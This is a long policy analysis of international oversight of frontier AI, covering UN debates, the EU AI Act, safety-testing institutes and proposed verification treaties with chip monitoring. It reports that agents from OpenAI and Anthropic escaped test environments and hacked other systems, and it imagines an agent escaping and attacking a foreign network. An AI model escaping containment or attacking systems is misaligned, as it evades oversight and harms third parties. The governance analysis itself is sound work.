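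The treaty also leaves out much of what a complaint about frontier AI would concern. It does not cover national defence, and its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Each member chooses how to deal with risks from private companies. The treaty does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state whose citizens' health data had been exposed during a test could therefore argue that the treaty covered the test.

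### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

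The network has no founding treaty, and it does not vote on whether a model or a government has broken a rule. Its members run joint tests and compare their methods. The institutes mostly rely on companies to give them access to their models. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The tests gave the British government some knowledge of American models, but the companies could have refused access.

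In September 2025 the American institute published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, but a Chinese official could fairly object that a rival government had chosen them, run them and announced the result. China was not a member of the network, so it could not ask for a second opinion there.

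### What governments asked for in September 2026

The AI bodies are weak largely because governments disagree about whether any authority above the state should govern AI. They argued about this at the UN Security Council on the day Albanese disclosed the database incident. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace.

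Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

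China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework based on consensus and said the UN had an important role. He accused certain major powers of using a technological monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony". The Irish Times reported that he also criticised Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. He said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

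China's position is compatible with very little oversight of China, though it sounds much friendlier to an international overseer than the American one. If decisions required consensus, China could block any decision about itself, as Russia did in the OSCE. Russia made a similar demand at the Council, where it wanted each state to decide its own controls over AI and governments to hold any international talks by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

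Two days before the meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels.

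Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The call is not binding and does not specify which capability levels would trigger a meeting.

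Its sponsors have left the institution's form open. Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but does not want governments to reject the idea just because it is tied to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take it up. Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and add detailed duties later, as they did with climate change.

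Some of the AI companies asked for more international checking than the American government wants. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and fast systems for reporting accidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The companies' support could make verification easier, but they cannot consent to a treaty on behalf of the United States.

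### The vote of November 2026

Two months later, a UN vote seemed to divide countries over AI governance. Russia had drafted a resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development and includes every UN member, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

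Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among those in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. The United States voted against, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Norway also voted against it, although its prime minister had just called for an international institution to verify AI safety. Canada, whose prime minister had endorsed that call, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance.

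The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many governments want oversight of frontier AI. The resolution would not give the UN power to inspect a laboratory or hear a complaint, and some states that want stronger oversight opposed it. It also excluded military uses of AI, on which Russia's position is quite different. In late 2025, Russia and the United States were among the few states that voted against two draft resolutions on military AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One draft, on the risks of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons, passed in committee by 115 votes to 8.

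American officials could cite the sponsors of the November resolution as evidence for their warning about authoritarian influence. A body that made binding decisions by simple majority might well produce results that Washington considered hostile. That risk is a good reason to want safeguards in the body's rules, such as independent experts or a larger majority for penalties, but a weaker reason to refuse any outside check, because American regulators would then be the only ones able to judge a failure by the United States.

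### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he and Trump agreed on one small measure, a hotline through which each country would alert the other to high-risk AI incidents. Trump showed no interest in going further. The Irish Times reported that he told reporters he would rather not integrate "because we're leading by a lot".

A hotline could be very useful in an emergency. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and that the US government was not behind it. The two states need no third party for this, and neither has to admit that it broke a rule. But a hotline works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American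 counterpart.

The United States and China also need to agree on which incidents to report. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, because governments have neither. A third country would gain only indirectly from the hotline. Australia, for example, could not use it to complain about OpenAI and has no right to know what Washington tells Beijing.

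### The European Union's power over companies

The European Union is the only regional body with binding powers over the companies that make frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so neither can vote on its decisions, veto them or withhold funding. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

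The makers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission suspects a violation, it can ask for documents and then examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, if necessary with access to the source code. It can tell the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company, which can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. An EU panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its maker. A foreign government can send evidence but has no right to a ruling.

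Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) had reported in October that the Commission was already asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

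Some lawyers make a serious argument that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The attack on another company's computers took place outside the laboratory, but nobody intended the agents to escape, so it was arguably not such a trial.

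The Commission could reply that once a company has put a model on the market, it must manage the model's risks throughout the model's life, so an escape during development is relevant to whether the company met that duty. This argument would not apply to a model that the company never sells in Europe. If the courts accept the exemption in full, the Commission could act against a finished product but not against the experiments in which a new model is least understood and may be most dangerous.

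The United States has no vote on these decisions, but it can put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his trade office named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. Most of this pressure concerned rules for online platforms rather than the AI Act, but the Commission has to expect similar treatment if it fines an American AI company. European governments also depend on the United States for much of their defence.

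Even a successful case would not produce a ruling on a state's conduct. The Commission would decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI had broken European law, not whether the United States had failed to supervise them, and the US government would not have to appear or explain itself. The same would be true of the Chinese government in a case against DeepSeek. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government laboratory with no European customers would not face a case under it.

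Companies can also limit the Commission's power over them. In 2024 Meta held back a new AI model from the European Union, blaming uncertainty about EU rules. A company that did the same with its most capable model would lose European sales, but the Commission could no longer threaten to take that model off the market.

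## Testing the proposed AI oversight bodies

No existing body could rule on a complaint that the United States or China had let a company build a dangerous AI system, but researchers have designed several that might. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, proposes that governments halt work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

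### A council of two

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). That limit was low even in mid-2025, when between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need advance approval. Members must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) at a site they have declared to inspectors.

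An Executive Council runs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, which can admit others. The Council must reach consensus to approve an inspection, appoint a director-general or set the budget, and each member can also veto the technical staff's decisions. No clause removes an accused member's vote, so the United States or China could block a complaint against itself, while an accused state outside the Council would have no vote.

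Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no treaty could work without these two states and that a small group can change the rules quickly. Those are good reasons to give both states a large role, but not to let either decide its own case. They compare the Council to the board of the IAEA, the nuclear agency, but no state has a veto on that board. They base their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty only a large majority can stop an inspection. In the draft, either Council member can stop one by withholding its consent.

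The same rule could disrupt the organisation's ordinary work. The two Council members fund the regular budget and must agree on it, so either could leave the staff without a budget during a dispute.

### A secret training run

Suppose a whistleblower tells the Australian government that an American company is training a model on 1,000 hidden H100 chips. The run will take 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10²² operations, so 1,000 would need about 23 days for this run. Australia learns of the run halfway through and complains at once. The company then needs another 11 to 12 days to finish.

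Article XI of the draft lets any member make such a complaint. Australia would notify the United States, the director-general and the Council, and the procedure would then run as follows.

| Time | Step | How the United States could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 36 hours | It acknowledges the complaint | Miss the deadline |
| Within 5 days | It explains what happened | Deny the run, or say that the treaty permits it |
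| No deadline | The Council asks the technical staff for documents | Withhold consent |
| No deadline | The Council approves a challenge inspection | Withhold consent |
| Within 24 hours of approval | It opens the site to inspectors | Reject the proposed inspectors, whom both sides must accept |
| No deadline | The Council decides whether there was a violation | Withhold consent |
| No deadline | The Council chooses a penalty | Withhold consent |

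If the United States cooperated throughout, inspectors could enter on about the sixth day, while the run was still going. The 24-hour limit for access is much shorter than the chemical weapons treaty's 108 hours. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles that leave the site during the 24 hours before entry. The Council can penalize a state by ordering more monitoring, making it give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions.

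A hostile United States could stop the case as soon as it reached the Council. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting themselves. But the deadlines cover only the accused state's replies and the opening of the site. The Council has no deadline, and if the United States withheld its consent, there would be no ruling. The company would finish its model a week after the United States gave its explanation.

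China would be in a better position than Australia to make the complaint. The technical staff must give Beijing and Washington everything they learn, and each government runs its own verification programme. Any declared run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If China suspected cheating elsewhere, its inspectors could refuse, without a vote, to approve American runs until they had an answer. That refusal would stop the company from training, unlike an objection in the complaint procedure, which stops the investigation.

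Australia would not have that leverage, but Article XII would let it act alone. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states will do something like this anyway, and that written limits would deter cheating and reduce abuse.

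Australia seems very unlikely to bomb an American data centre. China could do it, but it could put little trust in an American promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each such action afterwards, again by consensus, so China could block a finding that it had attacked without good reason. China might also be acting on intelligence that nobody else had checked, since the United States could have prevented an inspection.

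In a council of two, making the accused state abstain would leave its main rival to decide alone. The Council would need enough other members to decide a case without either of them. Scher and colleagues expect it to grow, but if it kept the consensus rule, every new member would also have a veto.

The United States could also leave. It would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to send its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment abroad, or disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties, and that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger alternatives, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches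 would not depend on a vote, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

### The same complaint before the Security Council

An agency modelled on the IAEA might bring Australia's complaint before a board of 35 governments that would decide by majority and have to report violations to the UN Security Council. The United States would have one vote. The board could demand access to the site and, if the Americans refused, publish a finding against them, which would already be more than the draft treaty guarantees.

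The Security Council could then order the United States to halt the run or impose sanctions, but the United States could veto either. If a resolution only recommended that the United States let inspectors in, the UN Charter would require it to abstain, though permanent members have long ignored that duty. Britain or France could also veto the resolution on its behalf. If the agency's board and the Security Council took a week each, the company would have finished the run before the veto.

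The draft treaty offers no better route to the UN. Scher and colleagues suggest that their Council could pass its recommendations to the UN, as the chemical weapons body can, but the accused state could block them first. Australia could still appeal to the Security Council on its own, but it would have no finding or inspector's report to support its case.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites the IAEA as proof that a power to refuse can restrain a dangerous technology. But an AI agency that copied the IAEA's unequal inspection rules would inspect Australia but visit American and Chinese laboratories only by invitation.

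### What inspectors could check

If machines could show whether a state had kept to the limit, an impartial judge would matter less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways the United States and China might check each other. The simplest is to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

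Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could repeat some of the jobs to check the record. They would then add up the recorded chip time and check whether the time unaccounted for was enough for a forbidden run. A declared site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million hours of chip time in 30 days. At the speed assumed earlier, a run at the 10²⁴ limit needs about 280,000 of those hours, or 4 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's chip time to rule one out. They would also have to repeat the jobs at a site that both governments trusted not to leak secrets.

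Scher and Thiergart see more promise in slow cables. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The groups could then run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and people on site to check that nobody replaces the cables.

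Most of the other methods need years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without these methods. None of the methods would directly reveal chips at a site that inspectors do not know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The company in the Australian example could therefore avoid detection until someone reported it. That is why both papers rely heavily on whistleblowers. The draft treaty requires members to offer them asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak.

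These checks could settle many arguments about quantities, such as how many chips a site holds, but someone would still have to judge which projects the rules restrict. The draft exempts medical and other uses that the director-general considers safe, and it restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Australia would also have to rely on what the United States and China chose to share, because only they are sure to receive all the data.

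Checks on training also miss some of the danger. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, but AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what finished models were being used for.

### Limits built into the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose controlling both the supply and the use of computing power. Their plan includes a worldwide register of AI chips, checks on buyers, export controls, production limits and restrictions built into the chips. In one version of these restrictions, a chip would stop working after a fixed amount of computation until its owner obtained a new licence.

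Under the draft treaty, the other side in a dispute needs American consent to begin an investigation, whereas with licences the American company would need the issuer's consent to continue. If its licence ran out during the dispute, delay would hurt the company rather than Australia. Much would depend on who issued the licences. A licensing office in Washington would not protect other countries against the United States, and an office that needed both American and Chinese approval would let either state shut down the other's industry. Another problem is that the chips companies already own have no licence restrictions.

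The limit on training also needs regular updates. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could match one that previously needed 9 × 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit regularly. In the draft treaty, the director-general can lower it immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change needs the consent of both Council members, so a state that benefited from an outdated limit could keep it by refusing consent.

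### Shared ownership and capped votes

Governments could also jointly build and own the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The members owned the system together, and their voting power depended on their investment. The American company Comsat began with a share of about 61 per cent.

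A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent. Important decisions normally needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, but they also passed if all but three of the board's members agreed, regardless of how much each had invested. A leading state with 40 per cent of the vote therefore needed three other members, however small, to block a decision.

That rule would suit a dispute over AI better than consensus would, though Intelsat never had to use it to judge an American violation. Its members were dividing the costs and profits of a telephone and television business. The United States had the rockets and the technology, and it accepted a smaller vote partly because a worldwide network needed ground stations in other countries. But an American AI company can reach foreign customers without a foreign government as co-owner.

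Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A small group of democracies would found a project with a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules should keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could reject any complaint against itself that was decided by simple majority. The smaller owners would still have engineers and managers inside the project, who might notice a violation long before an outside inspector could. China would not be a member, so a dispute between it and the United States would need another forum.

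### Two rivals without a judge

The United States and China could also inspect each other without an organisation. Washington and Moscow did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for thirteen years each kept inspectors outside a factory in the other's country to check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

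No third party took part in those inspections, and neither side had to accept an outside ruling. This arrangement worked while both sides wanted the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The regular inspections had ended in 2001, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The argument lasted until the United States left the treaty in 2019.

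A bilateral arrangement may still be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to accept, since neither would have to submit to a hostile majority. Scher and colleagues suggest working up to their treaty in stages. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure communication channels and tell each other in advance about major training runs. The new hotline between the two governments resembles the first of these measures. Advance notice would give each side something to compare with its own intelligence.

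But a bilateral deal could also let both leading states tolerate a risk that fell mostly on everyone else.

### Pressure from the chip suppliers

A few smaller countries have companies whose products both leading states need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips use. The governments concerned could refuse to supply a state that blocked an inspection, and they would not need the Security Council's permission.

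The threat of an embargo would work much better against China than against the United States. American companies design most AI chips, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The US government has already used export rules to restrict Dutch sales to China, and it could respond to an embargo by cutting off the parts or withdrawing military protection. China is building its own supply chain, which would weaken the threat over time.

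An embargo would also be too slow to stop a particular training run. AI chips last several years, so the company in the example could easily finish its model with the ones it has. A supplier would have to convince Washington that losing future chips would be worse than giving up the model.

The draft treaty makes poor use of these countries. Even a sale of chip-making equipment from one member to another would need the Council's consensus, so the Netherlands would have to ask both Washington and Beijing before ASML could sell a machine to South Korea. Scher and colleagues would let the Council admit states with special influence over AI, which would give the suppliers a say, but Taiwan's disputed status makes its admission unlikely. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could accept inspections under a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

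### Do states want a strong agency?

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that governments do not want anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The Global Digital Compact did not mention an agency. He also doubts the comparison with nuclear energy, which uses a known set of techniques and scarce materials. AI is much harder to define, and AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide.

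History gives him some support. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. But the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused to stop its own programme first. Governments have been just as reluctant to put armed forces under international command. Chesterman points out that the UN Charter requires members to negotiate agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal, but they have never concluded one.

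Finland and Norway later called for international checks, so some governments want more than he allowed. But his doubt still holds for the United States and China, which matter most. He also noted that the nuclear agency was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had produced no comparable shock. The escape of OpenAI's agents this year was alarming, but it did not persuade Washington to accept an international overseer.

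### Would fear enforce the treaty?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that governments could need much less enforcement than this suggests. The usual argument for an American race to superintelligence is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. An AI powerful enough to defeat a rival's army would also be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could end democracy at home. They conclude that a well-informed government should prefer that nobody races.

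They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. The scores below follow their example, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that imperfect checks would be enough, because a state would not need to be sure that its rival was honest.

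The result depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing while the other holds back. If American leaders thought they could control superintelligence and valued winning at 9 instead of 2, they would hold back only if they thought it more likely than not that China was doing the same. If they valued winning at 11, they would race whatever China did, and inspections would not change their decision. Trump's reluctance to go beyond a hotline while America leads suggests that he values winning highly.

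Katzke and Futerman openly assume, without trying to prove it, that states are rational and understand the danger. They do so because advocates of a race make the same assumption. Scher and colleagues, who fear superintelligence at least as much, concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

A false alarm could start a race to build superintelligence even when both governments want to avoid one. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspectors could convincingly lower its estimate of the second risk to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to wait. But a mistaken report of a secret Chinese project could raise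 that estimate again and start the race.

Their argument therefore implies that penalties matter less and credible fact-finding matters more. The draft treaty is weakest on fact-finding, because the accused state can block the inspection that might clear it. An innocent government would have good reason to let inspectors in, but it might still refuse in order to protect military secrets, and its rival could not tell whether it was hiding a violation.

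Katzke and Futerman expect secrecy to be a smaller obstacle for superintelligence than for most weapons, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep apart from their military computers. They acknowledge this would change if companies could train such a system with less computing power or across many small sites. Such a project is also hard to separate from ordinary business when the companies that train the most advanced models sell them to the public.

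### Private developers and a growing lead

In an AI dispute, the accused government may not know what a company has done. In a trade dispute, by contrast, it has usually published the tariff in question, and in an arms dispute its own forces normally hold the weapons. The United States could honestly deny Australia's accusation on the fifth day and discover on the tenth that the accusation was true. The draft treaty would then require it to halt the run, but it would do so only if it was willing to confront a company on which it might depend.

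Chesterman sees private development as the central difficulty, since the companies have the power to limit AI but little interest in limiting their profits. But private development also helps inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of these people, who can change jobs or talk to journalists more easily than soldiers can.

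Delay does more damage here than in most trade disputes. If a government lifts an illegal tariff after two years, the exporter has lost two years of sales. Once the American company has trained its model, it can copy the file in minutes, and closing the data centre will not remove the copies. The company can also use the model to help develop the next one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months. If one side kept training through a six-month dispute while the other obeyed the limit, the gap between them could grow a great deal.

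One rule in the draft could deal with this. If the technical staff cannot verify what the chips at a declared site are doing, the owner must switch them off. Members could extend the rule to any site named in a credible complaint and remove the Council members' veto over it. The accused state would then want a quick inspection, because it would lose computing time every day it refused one. Rivals might make false complaints to shut down each other's data centres, so the rule would need a short time limit and some independent test of the evidence. Switching off 1,000 chips for two weeks would do little harm to an innocent company, but governments would probably insist on stronger evidence for a site with 100,000 chips and millions of customers, where the harm would be far greater.
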